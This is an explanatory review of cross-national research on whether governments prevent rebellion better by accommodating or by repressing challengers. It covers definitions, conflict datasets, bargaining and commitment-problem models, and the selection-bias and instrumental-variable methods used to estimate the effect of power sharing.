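# Whether accommodation or repression prevents rebellion: the cross-national evidence

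## What counts as accommodation, repression and rebellion

A government that fears a revolt can repress the people who challenge it, or accommodate them by giving them part of what they want. Many governments do some of each. Political scientists have compared countries for about half a century to learn which approach prevents rebellion, and they still disagree. Theory does not settle the question, because either approach could plausibly prevent rebellion or encourage it. Arrests make it riskier to join a revolt but also give people a new reason to join, while a concession that removes a grievance also shows people that pressure works.

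There is also less research on concessions than on repression. In *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence*, deMeritt (2016) reviewed the research and found that states regularly answer dissent with repression, but that the effect of repression on later dissent varies between studies. Researchers call this the "punishment puzzle". Leuschner and Hellmeier (2023), in *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, measured how concessions affect protest at the local level across several autocracies, and knew of no earlier large study of the kind.

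Algeria in 2019 shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as accommodation. On 11 March, after weeks of demonstrations, President Abdelaziz Bouteflika announced that he would not run for a fifth term and postponed the April election without setting a new date. DW's *Algeria* (2019) reported that he also promised changes in the government and a national conference on constitutional reform. The Middle East Institute judged that the offer met the protesters' most immediate demand but left the transition in the government's hands. People celebrated that night, but on Friday they returned to the streets of Algiers. Reuters journalists put the crowd at hundreds of thousands, according to The New Arab's *Hundreds of thousands of Algerians take to the streets*. Bouteflika resigned on 2 April, and the marches continued into March 2020.

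Whether Bouteflika's concession worked depends on what it was supposed to prevent. The protests continued afterwards but did not clearly grow. An AFP correspondent, in The EastAfrican's *Algerians stage huge protest despite Bouteflika vow not to run* (2019), thought turnout that Friday matched the previous week's. The movement never became an armed revolt, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Bouteflika had refused.

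### The terms

Accommodation is any policy that gives challengers part of what they want or need, from a pardon to a share in government. A concession is a single act of accommodation made in response to a demand or threat. deMeritt separates procedural accommodation, such as opening talks, freeing political prisoners or reshuffling officials, from substantive accommodation, which brings the opposition into the political system. By that standard, most of Bouteflika's offer was procedural, though the constitutional conference might have led to substantive accommodation.

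Repression is coercion by the state against challengers or their supporters, from bans and arrests to killing. Arresting a murderer is coercion but not repression. Following the political scientist Robert Goldstein, deMeritt counts state coercion as repression when it violates freedoms such as speech and assembly, denies due process, or threatens people's physical safety. Closing a newspaper for its politics therefore qualifies, as does a killing by a militia that works for the government.

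Dissent is collective action, outside the channels the state provides, that seeks change by harming the rulers' interests or threatening to do so. It includes strikes, marches, riots and insurgencies, but not voting against the government.

Rebellion is dissent that is both organised and armed. Many studies use the definition from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group in Sweden. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines a state-based armed conflict as a stated dispute over government or territory in which armed force between two parties, at least one of them a government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict that reaches 1,000 deaths in a year is classed as a war. A rebel party must be an organisation that has announced a name for itself, so a spontaneous riot does not count as rebellion even if it kills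 thirty people. *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson 2022) presents a separate UCDP dataset of cases in which informally organised civilians challenge the state and at least 25 casualties result within a year.

Pettersson acknowledges that the threshold has odd consequences. Thirty deaths between June and September count as a year of conflict, but they may not if they are spread from November to February, across two calendar years. If two rebel groups fight the government and each fight kills 20 people, neither is counted, while a single group's fight that kills 25 is. In Eritrea, then under Ethiopian rule, the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but the fighting did not reach 25 deaths in a year until three years later. Had Ethiopia settled with the rebels in 1963, the dataset would contain no Eritrean conflict, and nobody counting wars would have credited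 the settlement with preventing one. Our World in Data notes that other datasets start at 500 or 1,000 deaths, and these miss more conflicts.

Onset is the start of an armed conflict, and recurrence is its return after a period of peace. UCDP records a new episode whenever a conflict restarts after one or more inactive years. This is a weak standard for peace, because a war that drops to 20 deaths for one calendar year and then intensifies counts as having ended and recurred.

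### Hard cases

A tolerated protest counts as neither accommodation nor repression. On 15 March, the police in Algiers stood back and let the march go ahead, but the marchers received nothing they had demanded. In a country that normally bans marches, however, people may well take toleration as a change of policy.

Leuschner and Hellmeier use a scale of seven government responses and count four of them as concessions: full accommodation, a material step towards cooperation, a conciliatory statement, and a "neutral" response such as asking a third party for help. They group events with no reported government response with those that have missing information. Most "concessions" in their data are weaker than the word suggests, because neutral responses are the most common of the four and full accommodation followed fewer than 2% of protest events.

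A promise that the government never carries out is harder to classify. Challengers must decide how to react before they know whether it will hold, so it makes sense to count the promise as a concession on the day it is announced and to record delivery separately. Datasets differ on this. Leuschner and Hellmeier count conciliatory statements, but warn that autocrats use "mock concessions" to buy time. The Nation-Building Research project, which tracks state policies towards more than 1,300 ethnic groups, codes the adoption of a policy regardless of its implementation. Coders for the Ethnic Power Relations project (EPR) count regional autonomy only if a regional government has real influence on decisions, whatever the law provides. The same broken promise of autonomy could therefore count as accommodation in one study but not in another.

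A bribe to one leader accommodates him but leaves his followers where they were. EPR's coders treat a similar case, a few ministers from an outside group, as "token" representation and still class the dominant group as ruling alone, according to *Integrating Data on Ethnicity, Geography and Conflict*, the article that introduced the project's 2014 data. That seems right for judging whether a group has a share in power, but it may be wrong for explaining whether a rebellion happens, because buying off the one person able to organise a revolt could prevent it.

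A reform for a group that made no demand is accommodation but not a concession. Data on groups' political status can capture it, but protest data cannot, since their coders record what a government did in response to an event. Both accommodation and repression are hardest to observe when there is no protest, which is also when they may have worked best. deMeritt describes work by Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad, who point out that people who expect a crackdown may never take to the streets, in which case researchers observe neither dissent nor repression.

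### Datasets and units of analysis

Most of the findings in this field come from a handful of datasets, and each one slices the world differently.

The UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset, which UCDP maintains with the Peace Research Institute Oslo, lists every conflict above the 25-death threshold for each year from 1946 to 2025. *UCDP*, a press release from Uppsala University, reports 65 conflicts in 2025, the most on record. Eight of those were between states and so fall outside the study of rebellion. Researchers often convert such data into country-years, so that Algeria in 2019 is one observation and Algeria in 2020 is another.

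The 2014 version of EPR covers 819 politically relevant ethnic groups from 1946 to 2013. For each year, its experts record whether a group ruled alone, shared power or had no part in the national executive, so the natural unit of analysis is the group-year.

The Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes project (NAVCO) covers only what it calls maximalist resistance campaigns, which seek to overthrow a government, expel an occupying army or secede (Mershon Center 2022). Its third version records individual events, and Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis's *Days of Rage* (2018) describes more than 100,000 hand-coded observations from 21 countries. Leuschner and Hellmeier grouped these observations into protest weeks, each covering a week's protests in one small square of the map. Their data contain 2,587 protest events in 18 autocracies.

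PA-X contains 2,257 peace agreements from over 170 peace processes between 1990 and 2025, according to PeaceRep's *PA-X Peace Agreement Database and Dataset now updated to Version 10* (2026). Coders have marked each text for 230 kinds of content. In PA-X, a peace agreement is a public document that aims to end violence and that some or all of the protagonists accept, though some local agreements come from conflicts with no more than 25 battle deaths (PA-X 2025).

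Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) measures political institutions, and researchers use scores like these to distinguish democracies and autocracies from the partly open regimes between them, called anocracies. The scores rest on expert judgement. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each indicator for a country. Experts can revise their ratings for earlier years, so V-Dem warns against comparing index values across versions of the dataset (*Download the data*, 2026).

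Some studies of aid to war zones compare attacks in districts that received projects with attacks in districts that did not.

A finding can be true for one of these units and false for another. Suppose a government brings one of two excluded groups into the cabinet, and the other takes up arms. The policy looks successful in group-year data, because the included group stayed peaceful, but country-year data show a civil war starting in the year of a concession. Or suppose that attacks fall in a district after aid arrives because the insurgents have moved to a neighboring district, which leaves the country as a whole no safer.

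The period studied also matters. Leuschner and Hellmeier found 40% more protests in the week after a concession, but they acknowledge that concessions might still deter a revolution in the longer run. In Hong Kong, their main illustration, protesters also continued after winning their original demand. When they repeated the analysis for whole countries, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant once they linked events up to 29 days apart. These findings are about protest, and applying them to rebellion would require a separate argument.

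Peace agreements come from places that already had violence, so evidence from them is much more useful for ending a war than for preventing a first one. In *Building Bridges to Peace*, Mueller and Rauh (2023) identified more than 440 power-sharing agreements of several types in data covering over 70,000 country-months. Almost 90% of the agreements did not bring violence to a complete halt. That figure alone does not show that they were useless, because governments sign them when violence is already severe. This is one form of the selection bias that affects all research on accommodation and repression.

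### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers report their results as odds ratios, hazard ratios or percentage-point changes. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double. A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among those that have not yet experienced it, and a hazard ratio of 2 means that this rate doubles. Studies of how long peace lasts often use hazard ratios. A percentage-point change is added directly to the probability.

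The invented figures below apply each measure to a country with a yearly civil war risk of 1 in 100, a reasonable round number for an ordinary country at peace. The last column starts from a risk of 50%, which might fit a country where fighting has only just stopped. The hazard rows assume a constant rate.

| Reported effect | Yearly risk, from 1% | Risk over ten years, from 1% a year | Yearly risk, from 50% |
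|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1.00% | 9.6% | 50% |
| Odds ratio of 2 | 1.98% | 18.1% | 67% |
| Hazard ratio of 2 | 1.99% | 18.2% | 75% |
| Rise of 1 percentage point | 2.00% | 18.3% | 51% |
| Odds ratio of 0.5 | 0.50% | 4.9% | 33% |
| Hazard ratio of 0.5 | 0.50% | 4.9% | 29% |

When the event is rare, the first three effects are nearly the same. "Doubles the risk of civil war" then means about one extra war in every hundred country-years, which is a large relative effect but still leaves peace very likely in any given year. When the risk is high, the measures differ, and an odds ratio of 2 no longer means that the probability doubles.

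Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse. Mueller and Rauh estimate that twelve months after a comprehensive agreement, the occurrence of violence is 20 percentage points lower and its intensity is 60% lower. The first figure is an absolute change in how often any violence occurs, and the second is a proportional change in how much violence there is. A 20-point drop is possible only where violence was already common, so no policy could achieve it in a country whose risk is 1%. Leuschner and Hellmeier's 40% is a proportional increase in the number of protests expected in the following week. It comes from a rate ratio of 1.396, which would raise an expected 5 protests to about 7.

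The rarity of civil war also limits how precise any estimate can be. A study of 150 countries over 50 years covers 7,500 country-years, but at an annual risk of 1 in 100 it includes only about 75 civil-war onsets. A policy that cut the risk by a quarter everywhere would prevent about 19 of them, so coding a handful of small wars differently could noticeably change the result.

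## When a challenger accepts an offer

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so a government and a rebel group would both be better off if the government gave the rebels now what they could expect to win on average by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders do not always strike such a deal. He was writing about states, but his argument applies to any two parties with something to divide, and researchers on civil war have adopted it.

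In his example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives both more than $30, such as $50 each or $35 and $65, is better for both than fighting.

The same reasoning works for a challenger who would win everything with probability p. If war would cost the challenger c and the government k, both measured as fractions of what is at stake, then both sides prefer peace whenever the challenger's share lies between p − c and p + k. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the combined cost of the war, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting costs something.

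The result depends on the parties not enjoying a gamble for its own sake and being able to divide the prize. A throne can't be divided, but Fearon points out that people can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, or even draw lots, as mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements both sides would prefer to war, but the parties have no way to bind themselves to those agreements.

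A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a bargain to fighting, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and nobody can make that side keep its word. The other side foresees this and refuses the bargain. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can trust a truce.

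Misjudged strength is a different cause of war from a commitment problem. If both parties in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy them both. Better information would solve that, but it would not help the gunslingers, who already understand each other perfectly. A commitment problem doesn't require hatred either. The side that breaks the deal may bear no ill will and may do so only because it has become able to get more. Hatred could also cause a war if people valued hurting the enemy enough to offset the cost of fighting.

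### A game between a government and a group

In *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, Wucherpfennig models this problem as a simple game. The government moves first and either excludes a group from power or offers it a fixed share, x. The group then fights or stays peaceful. Control of the state is worth 1, and both players know all the payoffs.

If the government excludes the group and the group stays quiet, the government keeps 1 and the group gets nothing. If the group fights, it can expect p − c, and the government can expect 1 − p − k. If the group accepts an offer of x, it values the offer at Ωx because the government may take some of it back, where Ω is the credibility of the promise, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (certain). The government keeps the rest, 1 − Ωx.

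Wucherpfennig adds a term, r, for the reputation benefit a government gains from fighting an excluded group, since fighting may deter other groups from making demands. The government loses that benefit if it has already offered the group a share.

Suppose the group has a 40% chance of winning, war would reduce its expected gain by 0.15, and the government offers a share of 0.35. Fighting is then worth 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 to the group. It accepts only if 0.35 × Ω is at least 0.25, so it must expect to keep at least about 71% of what the government has promised (Ω ≥ 0.71).

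In this example, war reduces the government's payoff by 0.2. If the government excludes the group, the group fights, and the government can expect 1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.40, plus any reputation benefit.

With Ω at 0.8, the offer is worth 0.28 to the group, which accepts, and the government keeps 0.72. The government would prefer war only if r were greater than 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32, which is nearly a third of the value of the state and well above the damage the war itself would do to the government. A benefit that large seems plausible only for a government that faces many other potential challengers.

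With Ω at 0.6, the offer is worth 0.21 to the group, less than the 0.25 it gets by fighting, so it refuses. Because the group will fight with or without the offer, the government excludes the group and gains any reputation benefit. The war leaves the government with 0.40, not counting reputation, and destroys the remaining 0.35. If the group could have relied on the government to keep the same promise, both would have done better, with 0.35 for the group and 0.65 for the government.

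The table adds some other offers to the same group.

| Share offered (x) | Credibility (Ω) | Worth to the group | Group's response | Government's payoff from offering | Government prefers war if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.35 | Accepts | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.28 | Accepts | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.21 | Fights | 0.40 | War in any case |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Fights | 0.40 | War in any case |
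| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | Accepts | 0.73 | 0.33 |

### Generous offers, weak groups and strong ones

Half of state power at a credibility (Ω) of 0.4 is worth less to the group than 30% at a credibility of 0.9. A government with a record of breaking promises therefore cannot easily compensate by promising more. At Ω = 0.6, raising the share (x) from 0.35 to 0.42 would be just enough to make the offer worth accepting, but once Ω falls below 0.25, even an offer of the entire state is worth less than fighting. This arithmetic probably overstates the value of large offers, because it holds Ω constant as x rises, even though a government that gives away more has more to gain by taking it back.

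The government also benefits from being trustworthy only up to the point where the group accepts its offer. Beyond that, more credibility lowers its payoff. In the worked case, the payoff falls from about 0.75 when the promise is just credible enough for the group to accept to 0.65 when it is certain to be kept.

If the group's chance of winning were only 10%, fighting would be worth 0.10 − 0.15, which is less than zero. The group would stay peaceful without an offer, so the government would not make one, however badly it had treated the group or however little it would have to give up. In this game, the government includes groups because they are dangerous rather than because they have grievances. Economic historians have explained the extension of the vote in much the same way, as a concession that elites made under threat of revolution because people would not have trusted a promise of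 redistribution.

A very strong group may also get nothing. At a 70% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.55, and the group would reject a share of 0.35 even if it were certain to receive that share. Wucherpfennig uses this to explain why Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria did not bring more Sunnis into power when the Arab Spring began. Alawites, who dominated the government, were about 13% of the population and Sunnis about 65%. Alawites had reason to fear that Sunnis, once in government, would remove and persecute them. This seems right about Syria, but it goes somewhat beyond the game, because it depends on whether the government could trust the challengers, while Ω measures only whether the challengers can trust the government.

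Groups between these extremes fight if excluded but accept a credible share. A small difference in a group's chance of winning can decide whether it accepts. At Ω = 0.8, a group with a 40% chance of winning accepts a share of 0.35, but one with a 45% chance does not. Wucherpfennig tested the game on data about ethnic groups and found that governments share power strategically and that sharing it reduces conflict.

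### Why the danger is greatest just after a deal

A group that stays armed can enforce a bargain itself by threatening to go back to war. Wucherpfennig finds that power sharing can survive even under weak institutions if the two sides are roughly equal in strength. But a peace settlement usually requires the rebels to give up the threat of returning to war.

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that civil wars are so hard to settle because the two sides must disband their forces when there is no court or police force they both trust. A government and a rebel group have to end up in one state with one army. Two countries that make peace can keep their armies, so if one cheats, the other is about as safe as before.

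In the worked example, suppose that disarming cuts the group's chance of winning from 40% to 10%. It is now a weak group, and the government can take back the whole 0.35 without provoking a war. If the group expects this, Ω is close to zero on the day of signing unless something other than the group's own strength makes the government keep its word. Powell finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, in which a large, rapid shift in power leaves the side about to gain strength unable to commit to restraint.

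This can happen even when the group does not fear a massacre. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Walter's rebels fear both that peace and a surprise attack. In *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (1999), Walter describes "security dilemmas in the reverse". In an ordinary security dilemma, one side arms for its own safety and frightens the other. In the reverse, each side grows more frightened as it disarms, more sensitive to small violations by the other, and so less willing to carry out its part of the deal.

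Walter considers several ways the parties might solve this by themselves and thinks none is enough. They could disarm in stages, but weapons are easy to hide, and an opponent who means to cheat can wait until the last stage. They could signal good faith, but a convincing signal, such as disarming first, is too dangerous to send, and a hostile group can easily copy a safer one. Even a plan that is 95% safe may look too risky to people who would be killed if it failed. She proposes an outside guarantor, together with guaranteed positions in the new government.

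Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the side that is gaining power does not limit its own future strength, as states do when they create demilitarised zones. In a civil war, a government might do this by letting the rebels keep some of their forces. Walter objects that this leaves a country with competing armies, which a settlement is supposed to end. That is a real drawback, but it might do less harm than having no settlement.

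Her evidence fits the argument but does not prove it. Of 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, 17 had serious formal negotiations, and nine of those negotiations failed. In five of the nine (Greece, China, Laos, Chad and Uganda), the parties had already agreed on terms, so disagreement over the terms cannot explain most of the failures. But some signatories may never have intended to comply, and five cases are too few to show whether bad faith or fear was responsible.

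Turkey faced the problem of sequence in 2026 as it tried to end more than 40 years of conflict with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). A law that took effect on 18 August defers prosecutions for five or ten years, depending on the offence. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), the measures apply only after security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist and surrendered all its weapons, and the National Security Council confirms the finding. The PKK thus had to give up its leverage before its members received anything, and the state would judge whether it had done so. According to The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms*, PKK leader Cemil Bayik objected that the law did not clearly link disarmament to a move into democratic politics.

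By late November the PKK had laid down its weapons, according to Inkstick's *After the PKK Disarms, What Future Awaits Its Fighters?* (2026), though questions about political participation and reintegration remained. So a group can disarm on terms it has publicly criticised. The PKK may have trusted the government more than it admitted, or concluded that it had little to gain from fighting, so that even a doubtful promise could be enough to persuade it to disarm.

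### What the game leaves out

Both players in Wucherpfennig's game know p, c and Ω, but real challengers hide their strength, or exaggerate it to get a better offer. Walter notes that rebels who wanted to prove their strength might have to bring their fighters out of hiding and reveal their weapons depots. A government that underestimates them may offer too little and end up in a war neither side wanted. Hidden information probably matters more early in a conflict. Powell, drawing on later work by Fearon, reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides should have learned a good deal about each other.

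The game also treats the group as a single person. Walter makes the same simplification, arguing that even perfectly united groups would face a commitment problem. But a share of power that satisfies a group's leaders may do nothing for its fighters, some of whom could keep fighting without them. The group's promise of peace is then doubtful too, because its leaders may be unable to keep it.

This account also assumes that the group's strength is fixed, although a concession can change it. Control of a region gives the group taxes, recruits and defensible ground, and a seat in the cabinet may make a coup easier. Fearon discusses this problem using the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A government might refuse a group a small concession for the same reason.

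The payoffs do not include anger, but one could represent it as a lower cost of fighting. If people who want revenge count the cost as 0.05 instead of 0.15, fighting is worth 0.35 to them, and they will accept the original offer only if they are certain to receive all of it. This probably understates the problem, since people who have lost relatives to the security forces may not be weighing shares of power at all.

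## Why dangerous groups receive more concessions, and how studies correct for it

In Wucherpfennig's game-theoretic model, a government shares power only with groups that would fight if it excluded them. If real governments behave roughly like that, the groups in power were already more dangerous than the groups outside it, and a simple comparison of the two makes power sharing look less effective at preventing rebellion than it is. Social scientists call this reverse causation, because the risk of revolt also affects the policy.

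Governments seem to favour groups that could cause them trouble. Galindo-Silva (2020), in *Ethnic Groups' Access to State Power and Group Size*, examined 575 groups in 181 countries from 1946 to 2021 and found that a group's relative size is a key correlate of its access to executive power. A large group can usually raise a larger rebellion, but it may also have more votes, so the correlation does not prove that governments include large groups out of fear.

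### How a helpful policy can look harmful

Imagine 100 ethnic groups. Fifty are strong and each have a 20% chance of revolting if their government excludes them, and fifty are weak and each have a 4% chance. Sharing power with a group halves its risk. Governments share power with 40 of the strong groups and 10 of the weak ones.

| Groups | Number | Risk of revolt | Expected revolts |
|---|---|---|---|
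| Strong, included | 40 | 10% | 4.0 |
| Weak, included | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| **All included** | **50** | **8.4%** | **4.2** |
| Strong, excluded | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Weak, excluded | 40 | 4% | 1.6 |
| **All excluded** | **50** | **7.2%** | **3.6** |

Sharing power lowered the risk of revolt among the 50 included groups, which would have revolted at a rate of 16.8% if their governments had excluded them. A researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that sharing power raises the risk by a sixth.

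The bias can also run the other way. A group inside the government is better placed to stage a coup, so rulers may exclude the groups that seem most likely to attempt one. Wucherpfennig calls this risk-diversion, as opposed to co-optation, in which rulers share power with the groups they fear to placate them. Suppose governments include 10 of the strong groups and 40 of the weak ones, and that sharing power has no effect. Included groups then revolt at a rate of 7.2% and excluded ones at 16.8%, so sharing power appears to cut the risk of revolt by more than half.

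Research on repression has the same problem. If a government cracks down hardest on the movements it fears most, repression will seem to cause revolts that would have happened anyway.

### Comparing similar groups

The simplest remedy is to control for strength by comparing strong groups with each other (10% against 20%) and weak groups with each other (2% against 4%). In the example, both comparisons give the true effect. But the method works only if researchers can measure everything that influences both the government's choice and the group's. According to Wucherpfennig, virtually all quantitative studies of power sharing have relied on this assumption. He doubts it, noting that a group's access to weapons, for instance, is hard to measure.

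Comparing groups of similar strength removes only part of the bias if strength is measured badly. Suppose a researcher misclassifies the strength of one in five groups of every kind. Among the groups that look strong, sharing power then appears to cut the risk by much less than half, from 12% to 9.5%. Among those that look weak, it appears to raise the risk from 4.9% to 6%.

Adding controls can also make an estimate worse. If power sharing prevents revolt partly by making a region richer, a researcher who compares only equally rich regions will miss that part of the effect. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias and usually guard against it by controlling only for factors settled before the policy began.

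Another approach is to combine many measurements into a single forecast of violence and compare cases that had the same forecast but received different policies. Mueller and Rauh evaluate peace agreements with a matched comparison. Matching on a forecast assumes that the government knew nothing important that the forecast left out, which is doubtful when the government has informers and the researcher relies on newspaper reports. It also requires that some cases with the same forecast received different policies. If the governments in the example had included all 50 strong groups, these data could not show how an excluded strong group behaves.

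### Colonial rule as an instrument

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that affects revolt only by changing the policy. Suppose a lottery raised the share of groups in power by 30 percentage points, and the share that revolted fell by 3 points. If the lottery affected revolts only through inclusion, then inclusion lowered the risk of revolt by 10 points (3 divided by 0.3) for the groups whose status the lottery changed. The effect on other groups might be larger or smaller.

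The instrument has to be unrelated to the hidden causes of revolt and change the policy enough to measure. It also has to affect revolt only through the policy. This last requirement, called the exclusion restriction, is the hardest to defend because no test can establish it.

Food aid poses a similar problem because conflict may itself attract it. Nunn and Qian (2014) therefore used American wheat production as an instrument, since the United States has given away surplus wheat as aid. According to *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026), they multiplied each year's production by the fraction of years in which a country received food aid, because a large harvest should matter most to regular recipients.

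Studies of power sharing have no equally convenient instrument, so *Who Inherits the State?* (Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman 2016) uses colonial history. It argues that the British tended to rule through traditional leaders, who kept their authority and could compete for national office at independence even if their people lived far from the capital. The French weakened such leaders and concentrated decisions in the colonial centre, so remote groups had less chance of entering the first government. The instrument is therefore distance from the coast multiplied by British rule.

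They applied it to 167 ethnic groups in former British and French colonies and found that earlier studies had tended to understate how much inclusion reduces conflict, as one would expect if governments mostly co-opt dangerous groups. Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2022) used the same colonial strategy in *Endogenizing Governmental Power Sharing and Its Effect on Civil War* and reached the same conclusion, though two of the three had worked on the original article.

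McAlexander (2020) challenged the link between colonial rule and inclusion. He reasoned that if indirect rule helped remote groups enter government, it should have helped them most in the British colonies that used it most. He measured indirect rule by the share of court cases heard in customary courts and found the opposite. He attributed the difference between the empires to their policies during decolonisation.

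Wucherpfennig and Cederman (2022), in *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace*, replied that a colony's average cannot show which of its groups the British ruled indirectly. They added that remoteness itself led to indirect rule. Across 15 former British colonies, the share of customary cases correlated at 0.66 with how far from the coast people lived, so McAlexander's comparison suffers from post-treatment bias. These objections to his test seem good, but they don't show that the original instrument is valid.

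A new analysis of 111 African groups used a different instrument, based on the expectation that groups with their own centralised states before colonisation would do better at independence under the British than under the French. Without the instrument, the coefficient for inclusion's effect on conflict was −0.162, with a standard error of 0.332, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With it, the coefficient was −1.360, with a standard error of 0.530. Both come from a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, so they cannot be read as percentage points.

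The direction of the eightfold change is more informative than its size, because the instrument may be weak. When Wucherpfennig and Cederman estimated inclusion and conflict together, the extra advantage of centralised groups under British rule was 1.030, with a standard error of 0.689, which is not statistically significant. They call the results preliminary because of the small sample.

The exclusion restriction could also fail if formerly centralised groups are richer and therefore more peaceful, whatever their political status. Wucherpfennig and Cederman tried to rule this out by controlling for soil quality, and the result held. These groups might also be better at organising a revolt, but that would make inclusion look less effective than it is.

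Blanton, Mason and Athow (2001) suggest another route from colonial rule to conflict in *Colonial Style and Post-Colonial Ethnic Conflict in Africa*. They argue that British rule left ethnic groups competing on more equal terms, while French rule left something closer to a hierarchy, and that competition can easily turn into conflict. A general difference between the empires would not undermine the instrument, because the reanalysis controls for British rule. But the instrument would be undermined if this competition were fiercest among the groups whose leaders the British had left in place, which seems quite possible.

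### Rain, protest and preventive repression

Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, used an instrumental variable to study the reverse question of whether dissent causes repression. Researchers have been so confident that it does that they call this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness", although the evidence is mixed.

Ritter and Conrad think that preventive repression hides the relationship between protest and the repression that follows it. Curfews, surveillance and early arrests stop many protests before they start. The people who still protest are unusually determined, and the government has learned that repression does not deter them. It may try harsher measures or make concessions, so protest no longer predicts repression. A government that did not repress in advance faces less determined opponents and is more likely to try force.

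They used rain as the instrument because it keeps people at home but, they argued, should not change a government's willingness to repress, since the leader who orders a crackdown is not out in the rain. They combined daily rainfall with news-based records of protests, strikes, riots and other antigovernment violence in 1,159 African provinces from 1990 to 2012, yielding more than six million province-days. They repeated the analysis for 48 American states from 1974 to 1995.

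| Sample | Method | Extra repressed events per extra dissent event | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, all countries | Ordinary regression | 0.233 | 0.003 |
| Africa, all countries | Rain as instrument | −0.087 | 0.100 |
| Africa, non-democracies | Rain as instrument | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| Africa, democracies | Rain as instrument | 0.271 | 0.068 |
| United States | Ordinary regression | 0.353 | 0.011 |
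| United States | Rain as instrument | 0.397 | 0.088 |

In ordinary regression, the "law" holds in Africa, but with the instrument it holds only in democracies. For non-democracies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.12 and excludes the ordinary regression estimate, so imprecision alone doesn't explain the null result.

It is less clear whether preventive repression explains this pattern. Ritter and Conrad could not measure it directly, so they used democracy as a stand-in, reasoning that constrained leaders face worse consequences for unprovoked repression. But democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways. Using rainfall as an instrument also shows only the effect of protests that rain can prevent. Those may be small gatherings that an autocrat would have ignored, in which case a large, determined march could still lead the government to send in the army.

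Ritter and Conrad used two measures of rain together as instruments, the day's total (in logarithms) and its share of the year's rainfall. In African non-democracies, a higher daily total went with less dissent, as they expected, but in African democracies and the United States it went with more. The reversal is puzzling because it should not happen if rain simply kept people indoors, though the two measures overlap, so neither coefficient is easy to interpret alone. The instruments passed the usual test of strength in every sample. A test for correlation between the instruments and the unexplained part of repression found no evidence of this in Africa. The basic American model failed that test, but a version with matched data passed.

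Miguel and colleagues (2004) instead used annual rainfall as an instrument for economic growth, to estimate how growth affects civil conflict. If rain changes both harvests and turnout at protests, neither can be its only route to political violence. This is less worrying for Ritter and Conrad because they use daily data, and one wet day does little to a harvest. Instrumented estimates also tend to be less precise. In *Binary response model with many weak instruments* (2022), which revisited the effect of growth on conflict, the instrumented estimates were larger than the ordinary one, but none was statistically significant.

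### Borders and lotteries

A regression discontinuity compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. If a constitution guaranteed a cabinet seat to every group with at least 5% of the population, groups at 4.9% and 5.1% should be nearly alike except for the seat. The design assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that nobody can manipulate which side a group falls on. Manipulation would be a danger if the government ran the census. The design also estimates the effect only near the cutoff, and a group with 5% of the population may respond differently from one with 40%.

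Borders can serve as cutoffs. *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* (2026) compares people on either side of borders between former British and French colonies in West Africa. Colonial borders often cut through ethnic homelands, so neighbours across a border often share a precolonial culture that control variables could not fully capture. But the borders also separate independent states with different currencies, different legal systems and sixty years of separate politics. The comparison measures the combined effect of all these differences, and too few people live close to the border for precise estimates.

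Randomised trials avoid the selection problem because researchers assign the policy at random. Governments are unlikely to choose coalition partners this way, but researchers have run randomised trials of aid in areas of insurgency. The results still depend on the assumption that aid to one place does not affect others, which is false if the aid merely drives insurgents into the next village. Findings from village projects also may not apply to sharing power in national government.

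### Modelling the government's choice

Wucherpfennig's solution was to build the government's motives into the statistics. He took the game between a government and a group and assumed that each side usually chooses the option it values most but sometimes makes mistakes. He then estimated the payoffs that best explain the record of which governments shared power and which groups fought. This is called a structural model because its estimates depend on a theory of how governments and groups make decisions.

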